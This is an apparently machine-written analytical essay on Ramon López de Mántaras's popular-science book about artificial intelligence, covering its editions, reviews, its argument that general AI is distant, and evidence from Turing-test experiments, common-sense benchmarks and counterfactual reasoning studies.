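# Ramon López de Mántaras's "100 cosas que hay que saber sobre inteligencia artificial": its claims, their support and its reception

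## The book, its author and how it was received

*100 cosas que hay que saber sobre inteligencia artificial* ("100 things to know about artificial intelligence", 2024) is a popular-science survey of artificial intelligence (AI) by Ramon López de Mántaras Badia, a Spanish computer scientist who has worked in the field since 1975. It has a hundred chapters of two or three pages each and was first published in Catalan in 2023, as *100 coses que cal saber sobre intel·ligència artificial*. The book covers what AI systems do, what they cannot yet do, and the social and ethical problems they raise. López de Mántaras believes that a machine with general, human-like intelligence is still far off.

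In slides from the same period, *¿Es realmente inteligente la Inteligencia Artificial?* (2024), López de Mántaras defines AI as the area of computer science that studies intelligent behaviour and tries to reproduce it computationally. In practice, he adds, this means designing software that can handle complex problems that people need intelligence to solve. The definition concerns what a system can do and leaves open whether anything in the machine resembles a mind.

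He then divides AI into two kinds. Specific AI, which he also calls "specialised" AI in the book, means a system that does one kind of task well, and in his view it covers nearly everything that researchers have built so far. General AI means a system able to carry out a wide range of very different tasks, as people can. In chapter 6 he gives the example of a chess program that plays at grandmaster level but cannot play draughts, a much simpler game, unless its makers redesign and retrain it extensively, whereas a human chess player can use their knowledge of chess to play draughts well within a few minutes. Specific AI can still solve difficult problems. López de Mántaras's slides include the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shape into which a protein folds, and he credits it with having largely solved that problem.

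Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit this division less neatly. A large language model is a neural network, a network of simple connected units that learn from data. Its makers train it on very large amounts of text, and often images, to continue a sequence. Given the beginning of a passage, it repeatedly produces a plausible next piece. Many tasks can be written as a text to continue, so one model can translate, summarise and write computer code, which makes it look much more general than a chess program. López de Mántaras does not accept that it is, and writes in chapter 1 that general AI remains very distant, despite what some people have recently claimed about generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like).

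### The author

López de Mántaras founded the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) of the CSIC, Spain's national research council, in 1994. He was still its director in 2018 and is now an emeritus research professor there. A career profile from CiTIUS, a computing research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela whose scientific committee he chairs, lists doctorates in physics from Toulouse and in computer science from Barcelona, a master's degree from Berkeley and more than 300 scientific papers. He also coordinated the group that wrote the Spanish science ministry's strategy for AI research. When he won one of Spain's national research prizes, the jury singled out his work on pattern recognition and on case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar one. The jury's statement, in CSIC's *Ramon López de Mántaras y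 Pedro Jordano Barbudo reciben el Premio Nacional* (2018), mentions applications in design, diagnosis and music. His current subjects include causal learning and transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another. The chess program in chapter 6 cannot do this, so the gap he describes between specific and general AI is a problem he works on himself.

He had written for the general public before. His 157-page *Inteligencia artificial* (2017), written with Pedro Meseguer González, appeared in a CSIC series whose name translates as "What do we know about?". He also still comments regularly on AI in the Spanish press. SMC Spain, which supplies journalists with expert comment on science news, lists him on items ranging from the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model.

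### Two editions and a puzzle about dates

In the acknowledgements, López de Mántaras thanks Jordi Ferré and Josep Maria Olivé, the director and deputy director of 9 Grup Editorial, for proposing the book to him in 2021. ChatGPT was not released until late 2022, so the book did not begin as a response to the excitement over chatbots, though it came out in the middle of it. Cossetània published the Catalan edition in September 2023 as a 320-page paperback priced at 16.40 euros. The publisher's description on the bookseller's page, Alibri's *100 coses que cal saber sobre intel·ligència artificial* (2023), focuses on the little-known ups and downs of AI's history and on applications that get less media attention but are "curious and surprising". Its opening lines do not mention chatbots.

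Lectio, another imprint of 9 Grup Editorial, followed with the Spanish edition in September 2024. Both editions belong to series based on the number one hundred. The Catalan is number 78 in "De 100 en 100" and the Spanish is number 37 in "Cien × 100". So the book's hundred short chapters reflect the publisher's format rather than a count of what readers need to know.

The Spanish text is hard to date. López de Mántaras dates the preface 1 February 2023, but in it he refers to the Catalan edition of September 2023 as already published. In chapter 4 he also discusses a survey by the computer scientist Ernest Davis that appeared in October 2023. He must therefore have revised the text at some point between October 2023 and August 2024, when the publisher prepared the pages for print. It is unclear how much he revised. The Davis passage is up to date for 2024, but readers can't tell whether other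 results in the book reflect the state of AI in early 2023 or a year and a half later. This matters because much of the book is about what AI can and cannot currently do, and the systems changed a great deal over those eighteen months.

### What the book contains

The hundred chapters fall into eleven parts, followed by an epilogue.

| Part (in translation) | Chapters | Number of chapters |
|---|---|---|
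| The start of a long road | 1–13 | 13 |
| Robots everywhere | 14–26 | 13 |
| Machines for health (*Machinas ad sanitatis*) | 27–34 | 8 |
| Climate change, biodiversity and geoscience | 35–45 | 11 |
| Exploring and observing the universe | 46–49 | 4 |
| The machine at play (*Machina ludens*) | 50–54 | 5 |
| Creativity in the arts and sciences | 55–63 | 9 |
| Language and communication | 64–75 | 12 |
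| Social impact | 76–83 | 8 |
| Ethics and regulation | 84–94 | 11 |
| Great challenges | 95–100 | 6 |

The first thirteen chapters deal largely with history and basic concepts. The next sixty-two, chapters 14 to 75, are mostly about applications, with titles such as "Peeling bananas", "Saving elephants", "Detecting earthquakes" and "Playing poker". Nineteen chapters cover social impact and ethics, and six cover the great challenges. These subjects overlap in places. For example, the part on language has one chapter with gender bias in its title and another with social bias in film. In the preface, López de Mántaras names education among the areas that AI will soon affect strongly, but curiously it has no part of its own and no chapter title mentions it.

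Each chapter is a short essay. Chapter 2, for example, starts with the self-propelled tripods and metal servants in the workshop of the god Hephaestus in the *Iliad* and ends two pages later with Leibniz, who hoped to settle every question by calculation. In between, it explains the syllogism, using "All Catalans are human" as a premise. Many of the chapter titles are jokes or allusions to films, and eight of the hundred are questions, including "Is the omelette too salty?" and "What's for dinner?".

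López de Mántaras names his sources in the running text, but the detail he gives varies. For the Davis survey in chapter 4, he supplies the author, title, journal and month. For a 2012 experiment on how tigers get their stripes, in chapter 3, he gives only the university (King's College London) and the journal (*Nature Genetics*). The table of contents lists no notes or bibliography, whereas his 2017 book with Meseguer ended with a three-page bibliography. A reader who doubts a result must therefore often search for the paper with few details. According to the acknowledgements, Jordina Biosca revised the whole text, the teacher Carme Ortoll read many chapters, and the ecologist Cesc Múrria went over the ones on biodiversity. The acknowledgements list no such specialist for medicine or astronomy.

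### The author's aims and his warning

In the preface, López de Mántaras says he wants to take the reader from the beginnings of AI to recent developments, with emphasis on its technical and ethical limitations and its social impact. Sixty-two chapters are about applications, though these may also discuss limitations at length. He does not aim for completeness, which he considers impossible given the number and variety of results. He favours recent, "sometimes curious" research, most of it from top journals. He hopes to answer some of the reader's questions and, above all, to raise others.

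He warns that this choice of material means many of the results in the book will soon be out of date, because AI is moving so fast. He still believes that the book gives a faithful snapshot of AI at the time of writing. Given this warning, it would be unfair to mark him down because a newer robot has since outdone one he describes. The warning less clearly covers his broader judgements, such as the one about the distance to general AI. He presents that judgement as a lesson from almost seventy years of research, and if it is right, it should still hold after a few years of new systems.

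In a note at the foot of the preface, López de Mántaras says that he uses "software", "system", "agent" and "algorithm" interchangeably, although they are not strictly the same. This makes the book easier to read but somewhat less precise. An algorithm is a procedure, while an agent in the technical sense perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Some questions about what AI can do or who is responsible for it depend on which of the two is meant.

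### Reviews

Little press coverage of the book is easy to find. Two reviews stand out, both in Catalan and both of the 2023 edition.

The longer and warmer review is by Antoni Hernández-Fernández (2024), who edited a collection of essays on digital creativity for the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya. It appeared in the journal *Revista de Tecnologia* under the book's own title, *100 coses que cal saber sobre intel·ligència artificial*. He begins with the confusion that followed ChatGPT, when self-appointed experts sprang up in the media "like mushrooms", and contrasts them with López de Mántaras, who had already seen excitement about AI rise and fall several times. He also recommends the 2017 book with Meseguer, but it was in Spanish, and he argues that Catalan needed a similar book that was entertaining, clear enough for any reader and up to date. He finds the series format well suited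 to teaching, most admires the part on language and animal communication, and calls the chapters a hundred marvellous morsels.

Hernández-Fernández says López de Mántaras shows that AI is neither intelligent nor artificial, which goes further than the book's opening chapters do. In chapter 1, López de Mántaras calls the achievements of specialised AI very impressive, and in chapter 6 he accepts that such systems display intelligent behaviour within a narrow field. His complaint there is that the field is so narrow.

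The review doesn't criticise the book, although Hernández-Fernández does criticise the next book reviewed in the same issue, a children's book about phones and social networks. That review objects that the typography and the level of the text suit older children than the intended readers, and that the book needs more female characters and scientists. The praise for López de Mántaras's book may be sincere, but it comes from a journal with ties to him. *Revista de Tecnologia* belongs to the Institut d'Estudis Catalans, the Catalan academy of sciences and humanities, and had published an article of his in 2022. He is a full member of the academy, according to Ajuntament de Barcelona's *Portrait of Ramon López de Mántaras*.

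The other review is a short notice by David Bueno, *Viure en xarxa* (2023) ("Living in a network"), on a page for the week of 21 to 27 October 2023. It almost certainly ran in the weekly *La República*, because the picture credit reads "LRP", the initials used in the web address of *La República*, where another book review, Llavina's *Radiografia d'un malson* (2022), appeared. Bueno pairs the book with *La xarxa secreta de la natura*, by the forester Peter Wohlleben, also from Cossetània, and links the two through the idea of networks, natural and digital. He gives López de Mántaras one paragraph, much of which lists questions about what AI is, how far it can go, and what benefits and risks it brings. Bueno describes the book as a collection of a hundred of the most common questions about AI. This description is loose, since the book consists of a hundred essays, some on subjects as uncommon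 as peeling bananas.

Neither reviewer tests López de Mántaras's claims, either by following up the research results or by asking whether he has good reasons for placing general AI far in the future. They also do not mention his warning that many of the results would soon be out of date, although Hernández-Fernández gives being up to date as a main reason Catalan readers needed such a book.

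## Why the book says general AI is far off

In the preface, López de Mántaras writes that AI researchers have already managed what looked hardest, such as diagnosing diseases or playing chess and Go, but still cannot make a machine do what looked easiest, such as grasp the deep meaning of language or interpret scenes in general. He calls this possibly the most important lesson of almost seventy years of AI. He explains that the easy-looking tasks are hard because of the surroundings in which they take place. Chess has a fixed board and fixed rules, but a machine that has to cope with a street or a conversation must make decisions with uncertain and incomplete information, in an environment that nobody has restricted in advance.

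López de Mántaras had drawn this lesson well before ChatGPT. His *Towards artificial intelligence* (2018) gave almost the same two lists. The book adds Go to the achievements and removes nothing from the other list. Perhaps the obstacle is real and remains, or perhaps large language models, which became prominent between the two works, changed his view less than they should have. Which is right depends largely on what he means by "deep". A program that translates and summarises handles some of the meaning of language, and he doesn't say in the preface how much more he would require.

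### Common sense

López de Mántaras thinks machines lack common-sense knowledge, the millions of obvious facts about the world that people use without effort. He calls acquiring it the main problem facing AI and thinks no system can move from specific to general AI without it. He gives examples in his 2024 slides: children are born years after their parents, people who die stay dead, and you move an object tied to a rope by pulling the rope, because pushing it does nothing.

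One of his examples is roughly "I pricked an apple with a needle, and when I took it out it had a hole". Grammar alone allows the hole to be in the apple or in the needle. A listener immediately understands that it is in the apple, because needles make holes in apples. Ordinary speech relies heavily on this kind of background knowledge, so a system without it would often misread what people say. He adds that common sense is fast but still takes reasoning, so a long list of facts would not be enough.

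López de Mántaras makes a similar point about images in *Intel·ligència artificial* (2022), an article whose subtitle, "from magic to reality", is also the title of the book's chapter 13, though the two texts may differ. He writes that a program can identify a person in front of a wall without knowing that people cannot walk through walls or be in two places at once. He also says that AI has been stuck on common sense for more than fifty years, and that researchers have seen no sign of a solution in the short or medium term.

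It is fairly easy to accept that a general AI would need such knowledge, but harder to accept that machines cannot get it from text. Few people write that the dead stay dead, but in almost every story with a death in it, they do. Training a model to continue such stories therefore favours continuations in which the dead character stays dead. A model could learn a good deal of common sense this way without anyone listing the facts. Current models can answer questions like the one about the needle, but it takes careful tests to tell whether they rely on something like knowledge of needles or on similar sentences in their training data.

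### Chess, draughts and programs with many skills

His other main reason is that nearly all of AI's successes are in specific AI. Chapter 6's example of a chess program that cannot play draughts shows why he thinks these successes are little evidence that general AI is near. A person who learns draughts after chess already has the habit of looking several moves ahead, the idea of giving up a piece to win two, and a sense of when an opponent is short of moves. The chess program's rules and its way of judging positions apply only to chess. When a person plays chess very well, we reasonably guess that they could learn other difficult games, but the same guess about the program would be wrong. In the 2022 article, López de Mántaras blames this mistake for much of the public's misperception of AI. People hear of a spectacular result in one skill and assume that the machine can do almost anything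 a human can.

He also describes catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill when it is trained on a new one. If a network learns to play Go and is then trained to tell cats from dogs, it will lose the ability to play Go. The network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, and the second round of training overwrites the values set by the first. He concludes that such systems do not learn in the human sense, since they cannot add new knowledge to old.

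Both examples describe real limits, but engineers have found ways around them. AlphaZero, the Go program in his 2022 article, also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. Its makers had to train it separately for each game but could reuse the same learning method. Developers of large language models mix many kinds of material in training, so a single network can learn to discuss both chess and draughts without losing one skill when it gains the other.

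A good language model has at least a partial claim to be general AI by the standard of chapter 6, which is the ability to perform a wide range of very different tasks. In a 2023 interview with the terminology journal Terminàlia, López de Mántaras used a stricter standard, saying that no single general algorithm exists that can perform *any* task. He noted that AlphaFold, the protein program, combines thirty-two different algorithms. General AI is indeed some way off by this stricter standard, but hardly any human would meet it either. By the chapter 6 standard, how far off it is depends on how wide the range of tasks must be. The distinction between specific and general AI worked well when every program did one thing. It now looks more like a scale, and he doesn't say in the opening chapters where on that scale general AI begins.

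In 2022 he thought it possible to develop, in the medium term, more generalist systems that would fall short of general AI but perform several tasks excellently. He expected them to combine learning from data with reasoning in a logical language. The first part of that forecast held up well. ChatGPT arrived the same year, though it was a neural network without the logical component.

### Symbols, neurons and minds

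The two parts of that combination come from the two traditions he describes in chapter 1. Symbolic AI works from the top down. Programmers represent the world in a language close to mathematical logic, and the program reasons over these representations and searches for a solution, using rules of thumb to avoid trying everything. Connectionist AI works from the bottom up, on the hypothesis that intelligence emerges from many simple connected units working in parallel. In the 2018 article, López de Mántaras explains the earliest such unit, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943. It multiplies each input by a weight and outputs 1 if the sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, exceeds a set threshold, and 0 otherwise. Training a network means adjusting the weights until it gives the right outputs.

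The symbolic tradition is based on the physical symbol system hypothesis, which could settle whether general AI is possible. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, presented it in 1975 when they received the Turing Award, and López de Mántaras devotes most of chapter 6 to it. According to the hypothesis, any system that can process symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. Symbols here are physical things, such as patterns in a circuit or in a network of nerve cells. They combine into larger structures, as atoms combine into molecules, and the system has processes that create, store, compare and change them.

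If symbol processing is *necessary* for general intelligence, then humans, who are generally intelligent, must be symbol systems too. If it is *sufficient*, then a suitably programmed computer could be as general as a person, whatever it is made of. López de Mántaras insists that this is a hypothesis, which nobody should accept or reject before it has been tested by experiment. He describes AI as the science that carries out those experiments.

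That is a sensible position, but it limits what he can conclude from the history. The claim of sufficiency is that a certain kind of machine can exist. Seventy years without a working example cannot refute that claim, though a single example would strongly support it. The record so far shows that the problem is hard, but it gives much less indication of how long the rest will take.

Telos' *La inteligencia artificial y el «problema difícil» de la conciencia* follows chapter 6 almost word for word in describing the hypothesis, but is far more dismissive of it, calling it false. The essayist argues that real understanding requires consciousness and that only living things can be conscious, so even an AI with a body could never understand the world. One reason given is that we can change a computer's software without touching the hardware, but cannot change a person's thinking without changing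 the brain. However, loading a new program does change the physical state of the computer's memory, which weakens this argument. The essayist also gives little support for the main premise, that only living things can be conscious.

Even if the essayist is right about consciousness, it would not follow that general AI is far off. In chapter 6, the book itself distinguishes general AI from strong AI, the philosopher John Searle's term for a machine that *is* a mind and does not merely simulate one. López de Mántaras holds that a strong AI would have to be general, but that a general AI need not be strong, because a machine could have the necessary range of skills without a mind. The first claim is open to doubt, since a frog may well have some sort of mind without being good at many things. But if the second is right, the absence of a mind in today's systems is no evidence of how close they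 are to general AI.

### The summer at Dartmouth

Chapter 5 presents a 1956 summer meeting as a warning. John McCarthy, then an assistant professor at Dartmouth College, planned it with Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They proposed that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They also claimed that a carefully chosen group could make significant advances in about two months on problems that included understanding language and forming abstract concepts. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the meeting, which lasted about eight weeks.

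Newell and Simon brought Logic Theorist, a program that could prove 38 of 52 theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. Arthur Samuel of IBM had a draughts program that improved by playing against a copy of itself. But significant progress on the workshop's main topics took several decades. At a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2006, the four surviving participants admitted that AI was much harder than they had imagined. López de Mántaras concludes that the pioneers were wildly optimistic because they underestimated how complex it is to model thought.

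López de Mántaras is surely right about the pioneers. But their story doesn't show that people who now expect general AI soon are making the same mistake, though a reader may easily conclude that it does. A bad forecast in 1956 shows that experts can misjudge AI badly, but not whether their next misjudgment will be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared about eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand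 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026.

Todd is not a neutral judge, because he argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030, and some of the forecasts he scores are his own. The errors were also smaller over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that median forecasts were mostly close. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The clear exception was a test called Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Overall, these forecasts were roughly right or too cautious, unlike those made at Dartmouth.

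I think a defender of López de Mántaras would reply that this weakens his case less than it might seem, because mathematics, like chess and Go, looks hard to people but has exact rules. Progress in mathematics fits his lesson rather well. Todd also notes that forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. None of these forecasts directly measures whether a machine can cope with an unfamiliar kitchen.

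López de Mántaras's own forecast is hard to judge because he gives no date in the opening chapters. He ends chapter 1 by saying that the road to general AI will be long and difficult, and that seventy years are a brief moment on the cosmic scale. He then quotes Gabriel García Márquez on the 380 million years that passed before a butterfly learned to fly. The quotation has no bearing on the forecast, because engineers took far less time to develop aeroplanes.

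### Words and the things they stand for

Outside the book, in his interview with Terminàlia, López de Mántaras makes a further argument about meaning. He starts from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who divided a word into its form and its meaning. Language models, he says, train only on the form, so they learn which words tend to follow which but cannot learn what the words stand for. Researchers call the task of connecting symbols to things the symbol grounding problem, and he describes it as open since AI began in the 1950s. Putting a language model in a robot might be a start, since a machine with a body could experiment with the world and begin to connect words with things.

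In the 2018 article, López de Mántaras traces the idea that intelligence needs a body to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In 1965, Dreyfus compared the search for human-like AI to alchemy, and he later argued that human intelligence comes from being in an environment and acting on it. According to López de Mántaras, Dreyfus ruled out strong AI only for systems without a body.

Acting on the world also helps in telling causes from effects. López de Mántaras argued in 2022 that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, cannot do this. In his example, a system that only looks for patterns will find that the cock's crow and the sunrise go together. Someone who can intervene could keep the cock quiet one morning and see whether the sun still rises. López de Mántaras therefore has hopes for developmental robotics, in which robots learn by interacting with their surroundings, as the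 psychologist Jean Piaget observed children doing.

The weak point is the claim that language models have only the form of words. In the same interview, López de Mántaras defines a large language model as one that trains on images and speech as well as text. A model that has linked the word "apple" to thousands of pictures of apples has some connection to apples, even if it has never held one. People also learn a lot about places they will never visit from words and pictures alone, although they start with a lifetime of experience with a body. He seems not entirely certain. In his 2024 slides, he writes that deep understanding requires an AI to learn a model of the world, and then asks whether it can do so without a body. He is firmer in the abstract of another talk, *¿És realment intel·ligent la Intel·ligència Artificial?*, where he says he will argue that interacting with the world through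 a body is important for understanding it.

In both talks he says, using a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that today's AI has skills without comprehension. In his 2024 slides he adds that generative AI is not the path to general AI but quite the opposite. Dennett's phrase gives little support to that claim. Scotto (2026) explains in *La "extraña inversión del razonamiento" sobre el lenguaje* that Dennett took from Darwin the idea that competence comes before comprehension and is required for it. On this view, understanding starts from skills that lack it. Language models may never get past that stage, but that needs a separate argument.

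In the interview, López de Mántaras concedes that language models understand language if "comprehension" just means producing text that people find coherent. He rejects this definition as superficial, with some reason. A more demanding definition could still be based on what a system can do, such as explaining a joke, noticing a contradiction or following an instruction in a new situation. Understanding in that sense comes in degrees, and researchers can test for it.

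If he means something beyond any performance, he faces a different difficulty. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2024) argue in *Do artificial intelligence systems understand?* that a system can solve a problem without understanding it, because it can infer from data a series of steps that leads to the answer. They agree with him that a system can have skill without understanding. But if a machine can solve problems without understanding them, its lack of understanding doesn't prove that there are problems it cannot solve.

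## What tests and research results show

### The imitation game

In chapter 4, López de Mántaras asks how to tell whether a machine is intelligent. He explains the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, using the parlour game it was based on. In the game, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman. The man pretends to be the woman and may lie, while the woman tries to help the interrogator work out who is who. In Turing's test, a computer takes the man's place and counts as intelligent if it convinces the interrogator that it is human.

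In the book's version of the game, the man wins if the interrogator can't tell the two players apart with more than 70% certainty after five minutes. Turing's paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gives both numbers in a forecast. He expected that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would pick correctly at most 70% of the time after questioning both players for five minutes. The 70% is therefore a success rate over many games, not one person's degree of certainty, and Turing did not make it a rule of the game.

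López de Mántaras writes that no program has passed the Turing test, despite some recent news reports. That was still defensible, though barely, when the Spanish edition came out in September 2024. Four months earlier, in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had found that interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. Each interrogator talked to only one partner, a person or a machine. The game in chapter 4 has three players, which is probably harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it with a real person.

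Jones and Bergen then ran the three-player version for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes, in which an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side and then said which one was human. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games, so they found it more convincing than the real people it played against. They chose Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, in 56% of its games, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

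The two successful models were instructed to play the character of a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang, leaves out full stops and knows little about the world. When they were told only to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and Llama 38%. Those scores would still meet the 30% threshold in Turing's forecast. ELIZA fell only seven percentage points short of it, which suggests that the threshold is low.

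The first of López de Mántaras's two objections to the test was that it measures the ability to deceive more than intelligence. The experiment largely supports him. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who picked the human because that player *didn't* know something, so a model did better if it hid what it knew. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style cannot explain everything, because the model had to seem more human than an actual person in each game. But that argument is about seeming human, and they agree that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence.

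His second objection was that the test covers only abilities that people can express in words. A robot also has to recognise what it sees and touches, and find its way around a room with people in it. This objection still fully applies to the 2025 experiment, in which players exchanged text messages of at most 300 characters. Conversation can still be a broad test, since an interrogator can ask about chess, grief or how to carry a full bowl of soup, but most interrogators in the experiment chose not to ask anything very hard.

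López de Mántaras rejected the Turing test before any model had passed the three-player version, so the 2025 result barely weakens his case. But if passing the test shows little about intelligence, then programs' earlier failures also showed little about how far away general AI was.

### Can anyone measure common sense?

López de Mántaras wants to replace Turing's test with a set of tests for the whole range of abilities that make up intelligence, above all the ability to acquire common-sense knowledge. According to the book, Ernest Davis's 2023 survey analysed twelve tests of common sense and found serious gaps in them, so nobody had a reliable way to measure how much common sense AI systems have.

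The figure of twelve is wrong, or at least misleading. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of research on how language models reason, reports that Davis's survey covers 139 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). They use text, images and simulated environments, and Davis found wrongly labelled answers, narrow coverage and confusion about what the tests were supposed to measure. The larger number helps the book's argument, because a field with 139 flawed tests is in a worse state than one with twelve. The survey is also older than its publication date suggests. *Surveys and commentary*, Davis's own list of publications, dates it to February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out.

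By then, language models had already done very well on one of these tests, the Winograd Schema Challenge. The task is to work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences where grammar alone cannot settle it, much like López de Mántaras's example of the apple, the needle and the hole. Its designers thought that a machine would need common sense to do well. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) doubted that any large collection of small questions of a single type could test common sense properly. They suggested probing a system's understanding in conversation instead, which is rather close to Turing's idea but with a better interrogator.

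HellaSwag is a popular benchmark in which models choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, call it one of the most problematic tests of common sense. Some of its answer options are ungrammatical. Models often pick the same answer even when researchers replace the scene with irrelevant text, so they cannot be using the scene to decide.

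Cleaning up the questions does not seem to solve the problem. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 models four well-known common-sense benchmarks and revised versions of them. They then tested whether the scores predicted performance on eight other common-sense tasks, such as understanding an indirect request or noticing sarcasm. The scores were consistently useful for predicting only a few, mainly working out what someone falsely believes and spotting physically impossible stories. A model's rank among the 23 differed by an average of six places between a benchmark and another task. The revised versions predicted no better than the originals. The models were fairly old and some of the tasks had fewer than a hundred questions, so the exact figures deserve caution. Still, the study supports the book's conclusion, almost three years after Davis's survey appeared.

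In his slides, López de Mántaras defines common sense as what everybody knows, but people disagree about what that is, a further difficulty he does not raise in chapter 4. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) asked 2,046 people to judge fifty statements each from a set of 4,407, saying whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most people would. They scored each person, and each of 35 language models, on how often the first answer matched the majority view (consensus) and how often the second predicted it correctly (awareness). The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, √(consensus × awareness), so a high score requires both.

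More than two-thirds of the models scored below the median person. The best one, Mixtral-8x22B, matched or beat 64.5% of the people, and some small models beat much larger ones. These results are weaker evidence that machines lack common sense than they first appear, because the statements include sayings such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", with which 57% of those asked agreed. Disagreeing with that saying doesn't show that a model fails to understand the world. López de Mántaras's argument is about facts that nearly everyone would accept, such as that the dead stay dead.

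SimpleBench comes closer to what he has in mind. Its 213 multiple-choice questions, including some trick questions, cover space, time and social situations and are meant to be easy for humans and hard for language models. Each question has six options, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, so guessing would score about 17%. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%.

OpenAI released o1-preview in the same month that the Spanish edition of the book came out, and an older copy of the SimpleBench leaderboard lists the model at 41.7%. GPT-5 reached 56.7% in 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro later reached 76.4%. In June 2026, Doroshenko's newsletter on AI benchmarks recorded 81.9% for Claude Fable. The software company Tabbit reports that Claude Fable's successor, Fable 5.1, scored 86.6%, which is above the human average.

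A three-point difference means little with only nine people, and Gevers and Daelemans's findings about multiple-choice tests may also apply here. The rise from 41.7% to 86.6% is much harder to dismiss, and it counts against López de Mántaras's view in 2022 that no solution was in sight. Whatever these questions measure, people find it obvious and models could not do it when the Spanish edition came out.

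### Reciting and reasoning

A high score might also come from memory, if the model saw similar questions in training. In his 2024 slides, though not in the book's opening chapters, López de Mántaras asks whether language models reason or merely "recite" a paraphrase of what they have read. He says the counterfactual test gives the answer. The test uses two tasks that need the same kind of reasoning. One is so common that the training data very probably contained examples of it. The other changes the rules so that examples are unlikely.

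He uses chess openings to test whether GPT-4 can tell legal moves from illegal ones. In one opening, White moves a pawn to e4 and Black a pawn to e6, then White plays d3 and Black d5. Next, White's bishop moves from f1 to e2 and Black's from f8 to c5. All of these moves are legal because the pawns have cleared the way for the bishops. The second task swaps the starting positions of the knights and bishops. The last two moves are then illegal, because the pieces on f1 and f8 are knights, which don't move along diagonals. Anyone who knows how the pieces move can work out both answers in the same way. GPT-4 judged openings correctly about 90% of the time under the normal rules but 54% of the time after the swap, when guessing would give 50%.

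*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) is the source of these figures. It tested GPT-4 on 400 openings and measured 87.8% under the normal rules and 53.6% after the swap. GPT-4 got these scores when told to think step by step. Without that instruction, it scored 73.8% and exactly 50%. To check that it had understood the change, the researchers asked where the knights and bishops now started, and it answered every question correctly. The result is stronger than the slides suggest, because GPT-4 could state the new rule but still failed to apply it.

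However, chess was one of eleven tasks, and GPT-4 still did better than guessing on at least some of them. The table gives some of its scores when it reasoned step by step.

| Task | What changed | Familiar rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a program does | Counting positions from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
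| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises that contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Judging chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Completing a set in a card game | One rule inverted | 100% | 61.0% |

GPT-4 got 82.7% on logic problems with false premises and added correctly in base 9 more than a third of the time, which a model that only recited would not do. Given sixteen worked examples, it scored 88.4% in base 9. But it did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, and this looks like an effect of memory. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist in varying proportions. López de Mántaras uses their experiment to support a much simpler conclusion, that the models neither reason nor understand.

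The experiment also has no human comparison. Wu and colleagues suspect that people could handle the new rules given enough time, which seems likely, but a person adding quickly in base 9 would make plenty of mistakes too. They tested a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. The result was more than a year old when López de Mántaras presented the slides in July 2024, and it is poor evidence about the models of 2026.

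### The applications since the book

A single research result about an application of AI shows that something happened once, but not how often it would happen again or under what conditions. In his slides, López de Mántaras warns that researchers often test a system on data it has already seen, and that other teams then fail to reproduce the result. He gives the example of two 2023 papers in *Nature* about AI that had supposedly discovered 2.2 million new materials and made 41 of them in a laboratory. By his account, most of the 41 had been misidentified and the rest were already known.

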